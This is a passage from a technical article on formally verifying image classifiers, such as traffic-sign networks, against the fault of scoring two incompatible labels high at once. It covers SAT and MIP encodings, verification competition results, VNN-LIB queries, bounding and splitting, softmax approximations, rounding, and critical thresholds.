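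Each query tested whether some input brings two match counts to a given threshold. The properties did not restrict the image, so the input set contained every combination of input bits. The solver had 90 minutes per query. The signed scores in the table were converted using the formula 2c − n, and all other entries come from the paper.

| Network | Threshold for both counts | As a signed score | Answer | Time without factoring | Time with factoring |
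|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 3 × 100 | 18 of 100 (18%) | −64 | satisfiable | 2 min 16 s | 54 s |
| Digits, 3 × 100 | 30 of 100 (30%) | −40 | satisfiable | 2 min 20 s | 57 s |
| Digits, 3 × 100 | 60 of 100 (60%) | +20 | satisfiable | over 90 min | 10 min 50 s |
| Digits, 3 × 100 | 90 of 100 (90%) | +80 | unsatisfiable | 2 min 5 s | 1 min |
| Signs, 3 × 500 | 90 of 500 (18%) | −320 | satisfiable | 10 min 28 s | 4 min 9 s |
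| Signs, 3 × 500 | 150 of 500 (30%) | −200 | satisfiable | 10 min 47 s | 4 min 52 s |
| Signs, 3 × 500 | 200 of 500 (40%) | −100 | satisfiable | 10 min 48 s | 4 min 19 s |
| Signs, 3 × 500 | 300 of 500 (60%) | +100 | unknown | over 90 min | over 90 min |
| Signs, 3 × 500 | 475 of 500 (95%) | +450 | unsatisfiable | 31 min 25 s | 41 min 9 s |
| Signs, 3 × 1000 | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | −760 | satisfiable | out of memory | 9 min 41 s |
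| Signs, 3 × 1000 | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | −640 | satisfiable | out of memory | 9 min 44 s |
| Signs, 3 × 1000 | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | −400 | satisfiable | out of memory | 9 min 28 s |
| Signs, 3 × 1000 | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | −200 | satisfiable | out of memory | 9 min 35 s |

(In the five-input example the bias counts as a position. If the last layer has a bias too, n is one larger and every signed score is one lower, which makes no difference to what follows.)

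The solver answered 12 of the 13 queries with factoring and seven without it. Factoring made the solver between 2.1 and 2.6 times as fast on six of the seven queries that it also answered without factoring. The 1,000-neuron network did not fit into memory without factoring, but with factoring each query on it took less than ten minutes.

In the proof at 95 per cent, factoring made the solver about a third slower. A smaller formula can still make the search less efficient. Some of this slowdown may be chance, because the paper gives one time per query and a solver with many threads can take quite different times on the same formula. All these times cover only the solver's work, not finding the factorings or building the circuit.

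### How high the scores were

None of the seven satisfiable traffic-sign results fits the fault Cheng and colleagues describe, which is classifying an image as both signs "with high confidence". All seven have thresholds below the neutral mark of half the positions. At the strictest threshold, 200 of 500, an image that just meets it agrees with each label's weights at 200 positions and disagrees at 300. Each label then has a signed score of −100, which means more evidence against the sign than for it. The query also doesn't require the two labels to outscore the others, so the classifier's actual answer for such an image could be "yield" or a speed limit.

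Almost any network would give the same answers at these thresholds. Fewer than one in 100,000 random hidden vectors with 500 values would leave either label below 200, so an untrained network would probably have been "satisfiable" at 40 per cent too. Consistent with this, the solving times for each traffic-sign network barely change from the lowest satisfiable threshold to the highest, which suggests that most of the time went to handling a very large formula and little to searching for a rare picture.

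The digit network at 60 per cent is the only satisfiable case above the neutral mark. Some input gives two digit labels at least 60 agreements out of 100 each, or a signed score of at least +20. This is a mild contradiction, and a solver without factoring did not find it in 90 minutes. By the limit on match counts, two labels can both reach 60 only if their weight rows in the last layer differ in at most 80 of the 100 places, so at least one pair of rows in this network must be that similar.

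The two proofs may reveal little about the layers before the last. Two labels can both reach 90 of 100 only if their weight rows differ in at most 20 places, and both reach 475 of 500 only if the rows differ in at most 50. The paper does not report how much the rows differ. Random rows would differ in about 50 of 100 places or 250 of 500, and training tends to push the rows of different labels apart, so both proofs probably follow from the last layer alone. The solver's 41 minutes on the 95 per cent query are not evidence that the earlier layers mattered, because a SAT solver works with true-or-false conditions, and a short argument about sums can become very long in that form.

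The remaining traffic-sign query has a threshold of 300 of 500, or a signed score of +100. This is well above neutral, and the last layer alone would rule out both labels reaching it only if their two rows differed in more than 400 of 500 places. The answer therefore almost certainly depends on the whole network, which makes this the only traffic-sign query from which the researchers could have learned something about their classifier. It is also the only one the solver could not decide, perhaps because, as Cheng and colleagues suspect, 60 per cent is close to the value at which the answer changes. The table has no threshold above 40 per cent for the 1,000-neuron network.

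The table also doesn't specify which labels the queries compared. They appear as out_1 and out_2 for both digits and signs. Priority road and stop are mentioned only in the text, as an example of such a property. Those two signs are numbered 12 and 14, so out_1 and out_2 may be placeholders or stand for other signs.

The paper shows none of the pictures the solver found and gives no accuracy for the networks. Postovan and Erașcu later found that fully connected layers capture the features of traffic signs poorly, and that turning the input pixels into single bits reduces accuracy drastically. The 2017 networks had binary inputs and seem to have been fully connected, so the traffic-sign networks may not have been very accurate.

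None of this affects the method. The study showed that, within an hour, a verifier can either find an input that makes a network with over a million binary weights score two incompatible labels high or prove that there is none. But the results are poor evidence of whether traffic-sign classifiers do this in general, both at 12 to 40 per cent, where the verifier found such inputs, and at 95 per cent, where it proved there were none.

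### Other encodings of binarized networks

Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017) worked on the same problem at the same time. Their paper, *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, came out in September 2017, a few weeks before Cheng and colleagues released theirs, and presented an exact translation of binarized networks into Boolean logic. Cheng and colleagues call the two approaches complementary, because Narodytska's group made the formula for each neuron efficient, while Cheng's group saved work between neurons.

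Narodytska and colleagues also covered networks with batch normalization, a step that shifts and rescales each neuron's sum using real numbers learned in training. This may seem to spoil an exact translation into true and false, but it does not. One of their examples is a neuron with two inputs, each +1 or −1, whose rescaled sum works out as

0.06 · (x_1 − x_2 − 0.5) + 0.106.

The neuron switches on if this is zero or more, so x_1 − x_2 must be at least about −1.27. The difference can only be −2, 0 or 2, so the neuron is on unless x_1 is −1 and x_2 is +1. The condition can therefore be written without real numbers, as a count of positions that must reach the neuron's own cut-off, which need not be half of them.

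The 2017 test checked local robustness and the equivalence of two networks, not thresholds on two labels. For up to 95 per cent of the MNIST images tried on a network of five fully connected layers, it either found a small change that caused a misclassification or proved that none existed.

Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022), in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, replaced the logical formula with a mixed integer program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose that a neuron adds up n products, so that its sum s lies between −n and n. A variable β that can only be 0 or 1 then captures the neuron's output:

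−n · β ≤ s ≤ n · (1 − β), output = 1 − 2β.

If β is 0, the sum cannot be negative and the output is +1. If β is 1, the sum cannot be positive and the output is −1. A sum of exactly zero fits both cases, which is one more reason to run any counterexample through the network itself. The format allows real-valued layers next to binarized ones, which a purely Boolean translation does not. The paper does not test the two-label property, which would need only two more inequalities, one for each label's output.

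Lazarus and Kochenderfer tested whether binarized networks are quicker to verify than ordinary ones trained for the same task. On MNIST, checking robustness to the smaller of two permitted changes took an average of 0.22 seconds per query for the binarized network and 5.5 seconds for the ordinary one. But the binarized network was provably robust on 88 per cent of the test images, compared with 94 per cent for the ordinary one. Under the larger change, the figures were 62 and 81 per cent.

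In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the verifier took 2.4 seconds on a binarized network and 41 seconds on an ordinary one. It found that the binarized network broke a rule that the ordinary one kept. A second binarized version, which received its inputs as 8-bit numbers, also kept the rule. Binarizing a classifier to make it easier to verify may mean that it satisfies fewer of the properties its designer wants to prove.

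### More accurate traffic-sign networks

The networks in these studies were simpler than a good sign classifier. According to Postovan and Erașcu, the encoding by Narodytska and colleagues did not cover convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the whole picture, and it had no public tool. In 2021, Amir and colleagues extended Marabou, a verifier for ordinary networks, to binarized layers. The extended version could not handle binarized convolutions either, and their network for pictures of clothing was only 71 per cent accurate.

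Postovan and Erașcu therefore built three binarized convolutional networks for the German signs and entered them in the annual verification competition in 2023. Two of the networks contain some real-valued parameters and classify 96.5 and 95.3 per cent of the test pictures correctly. The third is binary throughout and reaches 81.5 per cent. The networks have between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters, about as many as the 500-neuron network of 2017 would have if it were fully connected.

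The 45 queries concern local robustness. For each network the benchmark takes three test images and lets every pixel value change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15. Four of the seven tools in the 2023 competition returned answers:

| Tool | Counterexamples | Proofs | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | 18 | 0 | 1 | 30 |
| α,β-CROWN | 39 | 0 | 3 | −60 |
| PyRAT | 7 | 0 | 1 | −80 |
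| NeuralSAT | 31 | 0 | 4 | −290 |

Marabou came first even though it found fewer than half as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN, because the competition's rules penalize mistakes heavily. The results had improved by the 2025 competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 of the 45 queries, left the other two undecided, and made no mistakes. No other tool has a listed result for these networks.

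Nine of the 45 queries allow each pixel value to change by at most 1, on a scale from 0 to 255. Since only two queries were left unresolved, at least seven of these nine have a counterexample. Some of these counterexamples may be for images the network already misclassified, because the researchers picked the images at random. Even so, high test accuracy did not make these binarized networks robust.

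No tool proved anything about them in either year, possibly because nearly every query has a counterexample and there was little to prove. Even then, the results are no evidence that current tools could prove that such a network never scores two incompatible labels high at once. That proof might have to cover every possible picture, not just those close to one photograph.

### Thresholds in logic-gate networks

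Kresse and colleagues also use constraints on the size of a score in their work on logic-gate networks. Such a network handles only bits, as a binarized network does, but each unit is a gate with two inputs that computes one of the 16 possible Boolean operations, such as "and" or "exclusive or". The wiring is chosen at random before training, and training selects the operation for each gate. A gate can be described with a few logical conditions, whereas a binarized neuron with 500 inputs needs a counting circuit. The network counts only at the end, where a label's score is the number of ones in its block of output bits.

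Kresse and colleagues express a threshold on such a score with a sorting network, a circuit that moves all the ones in a block to the front. A block then contains at least 60 ones exactly when its 60th bit is 1, so that bit alone shows whether the score reaches the threshold. A test of the two-label property would require this bit to be 1 in two blocks at once. Cheng and colleagues tried sorting networks for their binarized neurons in 2017 and found them no faster than counting.

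Kresse and colleagues measure confidence as a label's share of all the ones in the output, so they also sort the complete output. For every possible total, the formula then requires at least one label to have more than a set fraction of the ones. They tested networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on tables of personal data, such as census and credit records. Each query took less than ten seconds for two example models, but on German credit data most models with more than 100 gates per layer exceeded a limit of eight hours.

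On the Adult census data, enlarging the output layer slowed verification considerably, while enlarging the earlier layers had only a small effect. More output bits make the scores finer and the sorting circuits larger. They also raised accuracy from 82.6 to 83.4 per cent in the largest models, so a designer who wants quick proofs about scores may have to accept a slightly less accurate classifier. The trade-off for traffic signs is not yet known, because the experiments used at most five labels and Kresse and colleagues leave complex image classification to future work.

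## Deciding the property for real-valued networks

The 2017 test translated binarized networks exactly into true-or-false conditions, but a verifier cannot do this for most image classifiers because their weights are real-valued. Instead, it starts with the range of values each pixel can take and calculates limits on each neuron's value, and finally on the scores. If these limits are too loose to show whether two incompatible labels can both score high, it splits the problem into smaller cases and repeats the calculation for each.

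### The query as a tool receives it

A verifier needs two files. The first contains the trained network, usually in ONNX, a common exchange format for neural networks. The second describes the input set and the fault in VNN-LIB, a text format for network properties. Afzal and colleagues explain that every tool in the annual competition reads such a pair.

Suppose that the classifier takes 30-by-30 colour pictures with pixel values between 0 and 1 and outputs 43 logits. To ask whether "priority road" and "stop" can both have a sigmoid value of at least 0.6, one writes:

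```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
; ... and so on to X_2699
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
; ... and so on to Y_42

(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
; ... the same two limits for every other pixel value

(assert (>= Y_12 0.4054))
(assert (>= Y_14 0.4054))
```

All the "assert" lines must hold together. The complete file has 2,743 declarations and 5,400 limits on pixel values, and only its last two lines describe the fault. (This is the older syntax, with one numbered variable for each input and output. The format has changed over time, so the file has to match the version that the tool reads.)

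The exact logit threshold for a sigmoid value of 0.6 is ln 1.5, or 0.405465…, which the file rounds down to 0.4054. This enlarges the search slightly, so a proof still covers every picture with two sigmoid values of at least 0.6, but a counterexample might have a value of only 0.59998. Rounding up would leave a small gap in the proof. If the network file's last step is the sigmoid, Y_12 is a sigmoid value, and the same two lines apply a threshold of 0.4054 to it instead of 0.6.

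The input limits must be in the units that the network receives, which are often not the units people think in. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues) describes this as part of a wider "embedding gap" between a network's numbers and their meaning. Its example is a network that steers a car in a crosswind. The program rescales positions from −4 to 4 metres into numbers from 0 to 1, so sensor readings within 3.25 metres of the middle of the road become inputs between 0.09375 and 0.90625. The paper's tool generates the query from a rule written in metres, so nobody has to convert the limits by hand. A sign classifier that subtracts an average colour from each picture needs the same kind of conversion.

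The steering rule requires a certain sum to stay between −1.25 and 1.25. The rule can fail at either bound, so the tool produces a query for each. The two-label fault also has two inequalities, but they belong in one query because the same picture must satisfy both. Separate queries would show only that some picture scores high on "priority road" and some picture, perhaps a different one, scores high on "stop".

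### Bounds and splits

A network with one input and two scores is enough to show how a verifier reaches an answer. Let x lie between 0 and 1, and let

y_a = ReLU(2x − 1)

y_b = ReLU(1 − 2x).

The first score is positive only if x is above 0.5, and the second only if x is below 0.5. They are never both positive, so the fault cannot occur at any threshold above 0.

The simplest method computes a range for each quantity in turn. Since x lies between 0 and 1, 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so after ReLU, y_a lies between 0 and 1. The range for y_b is the same. Each score does reach 1, y_a at x = 1 and y_b at x = 0. But separate ranges don't record which x produced which score, so they allow both scores to be 1 at once and rule out the fault only for thresholds above 1.

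A better method expresses the limits in terms of x. If the input z of a ReLU can be negative or positive, its output never lies above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends of the range. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, use this line as the upper edge of a band that contains every possible output. For z between −1 and 1 the line is (z + 1)/2, which gives

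y_a ≤ x and y_b ≤ 1 − x.

The two scores therefore sum to at most 1. If both reached τ, their sum would be at least 2τ, so the fault is impossible when τ is above 0.5.

This argument fails below 0.5. At x = 0.5, the two limits allow both scores to be 0.5, although the network's actual scores there are both 0. The verifier's approximation therefore cannot exclude this input, even though it is not a counterexample.

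Splitting the input range at 0.5 proves the fault impossible for every τ above 0. In the lower half, 2x − 1 is never positive, so y_a is exactly 0. In the upper half, y_b is exactly 0, so no input in either half has two positive scores. Splitting at 0.6 also helps, though less. In the upper part, y_b is still 0, and in the lower part the straight-line limits become x/3 for y_a and 1 − 5x/3 for y_b. These limits meet at 1/6, so the proof covers every τ above about 0.17, and a further split would lower that figure.

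The average is one case of a general test. For any weight w between 0 and 1, the fault is impossible if

w · score_12 + (1 − w) · score_14

stays below τ on the whole input set. The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of features, so a weighted average of two logits is just another sum of the same kind. Bounding it costs no more than bounding a single label. Setting w to 1 or 0 gives the separate limits again, so the best weight is never worse than they are.

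A weighted average of the two scores may fail to prove the property even if the verifier computes its maximum exactly. In the small network, the maximum of w · y_a + (1 − w) · y_b is the larger of w (at x = 1) and 1 − w (at x = 0), which is never below 0.5. When y_a is plotted against y_b, the pairs that the network can produce form an L along the two axes, from (1, 0) through (0, 0) to (0, 1). Bounding a weighted average amounts to drawing a straight line with all these pairs on one side. The point (0.5, 0.5) lies midway between the two ends of the L, so no line can have it on one side and both ends on the other. Splitting separates the two arms, so the verifier can use a separate line to keep each arm away from the region where both scores are high.

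Halving the range of each input works for networks with few inputs, such as those for aircraft collision avoidance, but a picture with 2,700 numbers would give 2^2700 parts. For images, verifiers therefore often split on neurons, considering separately the cases where a ReLU is on (its input is positive or zero and passes through unchanged) and where it is off and outputs 0. In the small network this produces the same split, because the neuron for y_a is on exactly when x is at least 0.5.

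Splitting on every neuron always decides the question. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, show that once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, a query of this kind becomes a linear program, a set of linear conditions that computers can solve efficiently. The difficulty is that fifty undecided neurons have more than 10^15 on-off patterns. Good bounds avoid most of these cases, because there is no need to split a neuron whose input is positive throughout the current case, or to split a case further once the bounds exclude the fault.

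Sälzer and Lange wanted to repair the proof that the problem is NP-complete. Such a proof requires a short certificate, and Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample without showing that its numbers can always be written briefly. Using the on-off pattern as the certificate avoids this gap because it needs only one bit per neuron. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with just one layer and one output.

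Current tools combine several methods. α,β-CROWN, which according to Afzal and colleagues ranked first in every competition from 2021 to 2024, computes bounds quickly and also searches directly for counterexamples. This search, called projected gradient descent, starts from an allowed picture and changes it in small steps that bring the outputs closer to the fault. For two labels, each step could raise whichever score is lower. Marabou, as Athavale and colleagues describe it, treats every neuron as a variable, gives all of them provisional values and repairs the violated conditions one by one while narrowing each variable's range. It is guaranteed to finish only for networks made of straight-line pieces, which can contain ReLU but not softmax.

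### One output instead of two

Many verifiers work best with a condition on a single output. A few extra neurons at the end of the network can turn the two-label fault into one, without any change to the verifier. The first way is to compute the lower of the two scores:

min(y_a, y_b) = y_b − ReLU(y_b − y_a).

The smaller of the two scores is min(y_a, y_b) = y_b − ReLU(y_b − y_a). If y_b is larger than y_a, the ReLU term subtracts the difference and leaves y_a; otherwise the term is 0 and y_b remains. The fault, in which both scores are at least τ, can then be written as the single inequality min(y_a, y_b) ≥ τ.

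The second way adds up how far each score falls short of the threshold:

s = ReLU(τ − y_a) + ReLU(τ − y_b).

Neither term can be negative, so s is 0 exactly when both scores reach τ. Afzal and colleagues prove this for any number of linear conditions that must hold together. For τ = 0.6 the small network gives these values:

| Input x | y_a | y_b | Lower score | Total shortfall s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
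| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| none (invented scores) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Both versions are exact. The lower score does not depend on τ, so the same extended network works for every threshold, and a counterexample can exceed the threshold by a wide margin. The shortfall is never negative, so even a strong counterexample only just meets the condition s ≤ 0, and a small numerical error can make it appear to fail.

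Folding does not by itself make the bounds tighter. To limit the lower score from above, a verifier needs a lower limit on ReLU(y_b − y_a), and a usual choice is a line λ · (y_b − y_a) with a slope λ between 0 and 1. Substituting this line gives

min(y_a, y_b) ≤ λ · y_a + (1 − λ) · y_b,

which is the weighted average again, with the slope as the weight. A tool that adjusts such slopes automatically therefore looks for the best weight without being told to. The extra neuron also offers a new place to split, between inputs for which y_a is the higher score and inputs for which y_b is.

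An engineer may want to check all 903 pairs of traffic signs in one query. The property then has an "or" between pairs and an "and" within each pair, which many tools handle badly. Afzal and colleagues report that competing verifiers accept any combination of linear conditions in the property file, but most are optimized for a list of conditions joined only by "and" or only by "or". Changing a tool requires a deep understanding of its code, and the code for some commercial tools isn't public.

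They solve this by building the whole property out of ReLUs. A sum of 0 means true for an "and", but a positive sum means true for an "or", so the signal has to be reversed between the two. In a simplified version of their construction, each pair has a shortfall s, the amount by which it misses the fault, and an extra neuron computes ReLU(b − s) for some small b. The total over all pairs is positive whenever some pair has the fault. It is also positive if a pair misses the fault by less than b, because the output of a ReLU network changes continuously and cannot jump at exactly 0.

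The approximation's only possible error is therefore to report a fault that does not exist. Afzal and colleagues prove that an "unsatisfiable" answer for the extended network also holds for the original one. For properties like the ones they tested, a counterexample can miss a condition by at most twice the margin. They set the margin to 0.0001 and saw no false counterexamples in their experiments. The number of added neurons grows in proportion to the property's length. For a single pair, the two exact formulas make the margin unnecessary.

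### Softmax thresholds

The VNN-LIB file can express a sigmoid threshold exactly, because the threshold corresponds to a fixed logit. A softmax threshold has to be approximated, because it depends on the exponentials of all the logits and verifiers usually accept only linear VNN-LIB conditions. Only softmax thresholds up to one half matter, since two softmax values can never both exceed one half.

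Athavale and colleagues start from a label's lead, which is its logit minus the largest other logit. Write g for the lead and n for the number of labels. Then

sigmoid(g − ln(n − 1)) ≤ softmax value ≤ sigmoid(g).

The upper limit applies if a single rival has all the remaining probability, and the lower one if all the other labels tie. The paper prints the logarithm in the lower limit with a plus sign, but the inequality requires a minus. The paper then replaces the sigmoid curve with 35 straight pieces that stay within 0.005 of it.

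For the highest-scoring label, the resulting error is at most

(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2δ,

where δ is the error of the straight pieces, so the last term is 0.01 in their implementation. With two labels the fraction is 0, because softmax is then exactly a sigmoid. It is 0.5 with 10 labels and about 0.73 with 43. A traffic sign that leads its closest rival by 1.87, for example, can have any softmax value from 0.13 to 0.87, depending on the other 41 labels. An approximation that uses only the lead cannot tell these cases apart.

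Teuber and colleagues avoid the 35 pieces by using n − 1 linear conditions directly. If a label has a softmax value of at least τ, its logit must exceed each of the other n − 1 logits by at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)). They needed this approximation to prove that a pruned network, one with parts removed to make it faster, gives the same label as the original whenever the original is confident.

The error of these conditions shrinks as the threshold rises. With 43 labels, logits that satisfy the conditions for 0.9 may have a true softmax value of only 0.18. The lowest true value is 0.70 for a threshold of 0.99 and 0.96 for 0.999. In the worst case, the error equals the fraction in the bound of Athavale and colleagues, and it approaches zero as the threshold approaches 1. The smaller error is of little use for checking whether two incompatible labels both score high, because Teuber and colleagues state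 their result for thresholds of 0.5 and above. Two labels cannot both score above 0.5, and both scoring exactly 0.5 is a limiting case.

Afzal and colleagues allow lower thresholds. At 40 per cent, their condition is that the label's logit lies at most ln 1.5, or about 0.41, below every other logit. Two labels out of 43 then give 84 linear conditions:

z_12 ≥ z_j − 0.41 for every other label j

z_14 ≥ z_j − 0.41 for every other label j.

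Every picture with two softmax values of 0.4 satisfies all of them. If the verifier proves that no picture does, the fault is impossible. A picture that does satisfy them may be nowhere near a fault, however. By the error bound of Afzal and colleagues, a label that meets its conditions can have a true confidence as low as

100 / (1 + 42 · 1.5) = 1.56 per cent.

The 84 conditions can hold even when both labels have low softmax values. If "priority road" and "stop" tie and the other 41 logits are all 0.41 higher, the conditions hold, but each sign's softmax value is only about 0.016, less than the 0.023 it would get if all 43 labels scored the same. A tool that reported this picture as a contradiction at 40 per cent would be wrong about both labels. Anyone who uses these conditions has to calculate the true softmax values of every counterexample.

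Using both labels together tightens the conditions. The rest of this calculation is arithmetic from the softmax formula, not a published method for this property. If two labels score at least 0.4 each, any third scores at most 0.2, so both of their logits must exceed every other logit by at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The earlier conditions allowed them to be up to 0.41 below another logit. With the tighter conditions, and a difference of up to 0.41 between the two signs' own logits, the lowest possible true score rises from 1.6 to about 4.3 per cent, still far below the required 40.

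The remaining error comes from replacing a curved boundary with flat ones. The exact condition for label 12 at τ = 0.4 is

exp(z_0 − z_12) + exp(z_1 − z_12) + … + exp(z_42 − z_12) ≤ 1/0.4 = 2.5,

which is the softmax formula turned upside down. A sum of exponentials like this one is a convex function. The logits that satisfy the condition therefore form a convex set, meaning that if two lists of logits satisfy it, every blend of the two does so as well. Wei and colleagues use the same fact in another form, that the logarithm of a softmax value is a concave function of the logits. The fault requires the condition for label 12 and the one for label 14, and the overlap of two convex sets is also convex.

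A flat surface that touches the boundary of a convex set has the entire set on one side. A verifier can therefore add as many linear conditions of this kind as it likes, placing them where the approximation is too loose, and never exclude a real fault. One such condition compares averages. Since the other 41 labels share at most 0.2, the average logit of the two signs must exceed the average of the other 41 by at least

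ln(0.4 · 41 / 0.2) = ln 82, or about 4.4.

This rules out the false counterexample above, in which the other 41 logits were higher than those of the two signs. Some false counterexamples remain, because one very low logit can pull the average down while the other 40 stay close to the top. The verifier can exclude that case with another flat surface, and keep adding surfaces until it finds a true counterexample or no candidates remain.

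With every ReLU fixed as on or off, the logits are linear in the pixel values, and searching for the exact softmax fault becomes a convex optimization problem. Such problems take longer to solve than linear programs, but standard methods can solve them to within a small numerical tolerance. The main difficulty, as with sigmoid scores, is the number of on-off patterns.

Some image classifiers, such as transformers, also contain softmax functions in their middle layers, where they use them to set how strongly each part of the input influences the others. A verifier then needs numerical upper and lower limits on the softmax values, even if the fault concerns only logits. Wei and colleagues derive curved limits and prove that they are tighter than the straight-line limits in earlier work. In their numerical comparison, their best upper limit roughly halved the gap left by their first version.

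### Experiments on large networks

Afzal and colleagues tested their added layers on 8,870 benchmarks, each consisting of a network and a property. The networks ranged from a handwritten-digit network with 512 ReLUs to VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The properties were all variants of local robustness, and none was the two-label fault. One variant ignores a wrong label if its softmax value is below a threshold, another forbids large drops in confidence, and a third requires the two highest-scoring labels to stay the same.

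The comparison between Marabou and α,β-CROWN covers only the digit networks, because Marabou ran out of memory on many of the others. On the digit networks, α,β-CROWN with the added layers did better than Marabou with or without them. Marabou also did better with the added layers than with the same property given as a direct list of constraints. This is encouraging for folding the two-label query into added layers, although the gain may depend on how complicated the property is.

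For ordinary robustness, the verifier proved only six of the largest network's 18 benchmarks. It found a counterexample to one and ran out of time on the other 11, which stayed undecided at every confidence threshold. Many of the runs did not fit into 32 GB of graphics memory, so the researchers moved them to a CPU. The queries covered only small changes to a photograph.

More complicated properties also led to more timeouts. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, 13 per cent of the ordinary robustness queries timed out, compared with 41 per cent of those that required the two highest labels to stay the same. A query about one pair of signs has only two output conditions, so its difficulty should be closer to that of the ordinary queries, but a query about all 903 pairs could well be as hard as the two-label ones.

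The benchmarks included the three binarized networks that Postovan and Erașcu had built for German traffic signs. Of the 45 queries, 42 had a counterexample and three timed out. The results were the same when a wrong label counted only if its softmax value was at least 98 per cent. In one case, a network classified a picture of an 80 km/h sign correctly with 100 per cent confidence. After pixel values changed by at most 5 on a scale from 0 to 255, it classified the picture as a 120 km/h sign with 99.99 per cent confidence.

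Here the two incompatible labels score high on separate, almost identical pictures. A softmax query for this pair at 40 per cent might still be unsatisfiable, because binarized layers' outputs change in jumps, so the scores may switch from one sign to the other without a near-tie in between.

### Rounding

All these methods treat the network as a formula over real numbers, but the program in a car computes with a limited number of digits. In single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds from left to right, because rounding drops the 1. If it subtracts first, the result is 1. Different chips and software libraries may add a neuron's terms in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different scores. A proof about the formula does not automatically hold for any of these programs.

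A proof about the exact network can also cover the deployed program if it includes a margin for the difference between their logits. Suppose that this difference never exceeds 0.01 on the input set. To guarantee that the program's sigmoid values for the two labels never both reach 0.9, which corresponds to logits of 2.197, it is enough to prove that the exact logits never both reach 2.187, or sigmoid values of about 0.899. With an error this small, the threshold barely changes. Proving that the error stays this small for every picture in the set is harder, since differences measured on test photographs don't establish a maximum.

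The verifier also rounds in its own calculations. If it finds that the lower of two scores never exceeds 0.5999999, its proof for a threshold of 0.6 depends on the seventh decimal place. Rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down keeps the proof valid but makes the bounds slightly looser. Afzal and colleagues warn of a similar problem with the margin in their added layers. The margin should be as small as possible but no smaller than the solver's precision, or the results become numerically unstable.

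Engineers often convert a network to 8-bit numbers to save memory and time. This changes the weights, so the new network needs its own proof or a proven relation to the original. Teuber and colleagues study one such relation, ε-equivalence, in which the outputs of two networks differ by less than ε for every input in the set. If the original network never gives both labels logits of at least t, the new one never gives both labels logits of t + ε or more.

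Teuber and colleagues built a tool, VeryDiff, that bounds each of the two networks separately and also bounds the difference between them layer by layer. On networks for handwritten digits, it proved ε-equivalence in 352 cases, compared with 175 for α,β-CROWN. Those tests compared networks before and after pruning, not before and after conversion to 8 bits, and both networks were formulas over real numbers. The method can therefore transfer a proof to a network with changed weights, but the proof still needs a separate margin for rounding in the final program.

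Checking a counterexample requires less theory. One rounds the pixel values to whole numbers that an image file can store, then runs the picture through the deployed program. If both scores still reach the threshold, the fault is real, whatever approximations the verifier used to find it. If either score falls just short, the picture shows only that the program comes close to the fault, and a nearby picture may still produce it.

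## Finding the threshold at which the answer changes

Suppose that two sign classifiers both pass at a sigmoid threshold of 0.9. On the first, no picture in the input set scores more than 0.35 on both "priority road" and "stop". On the second, some picture scores 0.89 on both. The verifier returns "unsatisfiable" for each, and nothing in the answer separates the comfortable pass from the narrow one. The critical threshold does. It is the largest threshold at which the fault is possible:

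τ* = the maximum, over all pictures x in the input set, of min(score_12(x), score_14(x)).

A picture produces the fault when the lower of its two scores reaches the threshold. If τ* is the largest value that this lower score takes on any picture, the property is satisfiable at every threshold up to τ* and unsatisfiable above it. A reader who finds 0.9 too lenient can use τ* to get the answer for 0.7 without running the verifier again.

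Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020) argue for computing such maxima in general in *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*. An engineer may want to know how far a small error in a camera image could turn a car's steering wheel, and a single yes-or-no answer can't provide that. Loose limits don't help much either. Knowing only that the most extreme angle lies between −40 and 80 degrees reveals little about how the car will behave.

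### Closing in from both sides

Every picture in the input set gives a lower limit on τ*, namely the lower of its two scores. Every proof gives an upper limit. The search for τ* moves the two towards each other:

1. Calculate the output-layer limit, which caps τ* before any search.
2. Run the available photographs through the network, then use gradient search to look for pictures on which both scores are higher. The best picture sets the lower limit.
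3. Ask the verifier about a threshold halfway between the limits.
4. If the answer is "satisfiable", run the counterexample through the network and raise the lower limit to the lower of its two scores, which may be well above the threshold in the query. If the answer is "unsatisfiable", bring the upper limit down to that threshold.
5. Repeat until the gap is small enough or the verifier runs out of time.

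Each decided query at least halves the gap. For sigmoid values, seven queries narrow it to less than 0.01. (Gradient search needs a substitute in a binarized network, whose outputs change in jumps and have no useful slope. One can flip input bits and keep the flips that help.)

Step 2 deserves some effort, because photographs alone give weak limits. In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) computed a quantity closely related to τ*. They define confidence as the gap between the top label's score and the next-highest score, and look for the smallest confidence at which a given change to the picture, such as blackening a small square, can no longer alter the label. Their tool, VHAGaR, obtained lower limits 9.2 times as high as those from sampling a dataset and 25.6 times as high as those from random inputs. It starts with an attack that searches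 for high-confidence inputs whose label the change can still alter. The highest confidence found this way also speeds up the proof, because the solver can discard any part of the search that cannot contain a higher one.

### Bisecting the published answers

The 2017 results for binarized networks already contain both kinds of limit, which can serve as a starting point if every query on a network compared the same two labels.

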